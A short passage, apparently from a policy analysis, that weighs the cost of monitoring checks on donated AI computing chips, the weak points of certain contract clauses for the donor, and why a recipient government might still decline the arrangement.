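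The checks are not very expensive. If the Operator hires 12 people at $50,000 each, spends $500,000 on monitoring software and pays $400,000 for an outside audit, the checks cost $1.5 million a year. That is $7.5 million over five years, or an eighth of the price of the chips. Paying in advance matters because it gives the Operator some warning of a funding gap, which would otherwise interrupt the monitoring.

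Clause 3 is the weakest. The donor agency can choose its suppliers, but it can't promise that its own parliament will keep funding checks on computing at home, and few chip sellers may be willing to accept the terms. Clause 6 is the donor's biggest risk, because in two years one government could refuse to renew and keep its share of access to chips that are already running. The donor could reduce that risk by paying for electricity and repairs in instalments, so it still has something to offer at renewal.

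A government could consider all this and still refuse. Its students might dislike the identity checks, or another supplier might offer chips without checks. The donor would then still have to pay for that country's health and language projects, and the government would be no worse off for refusing.
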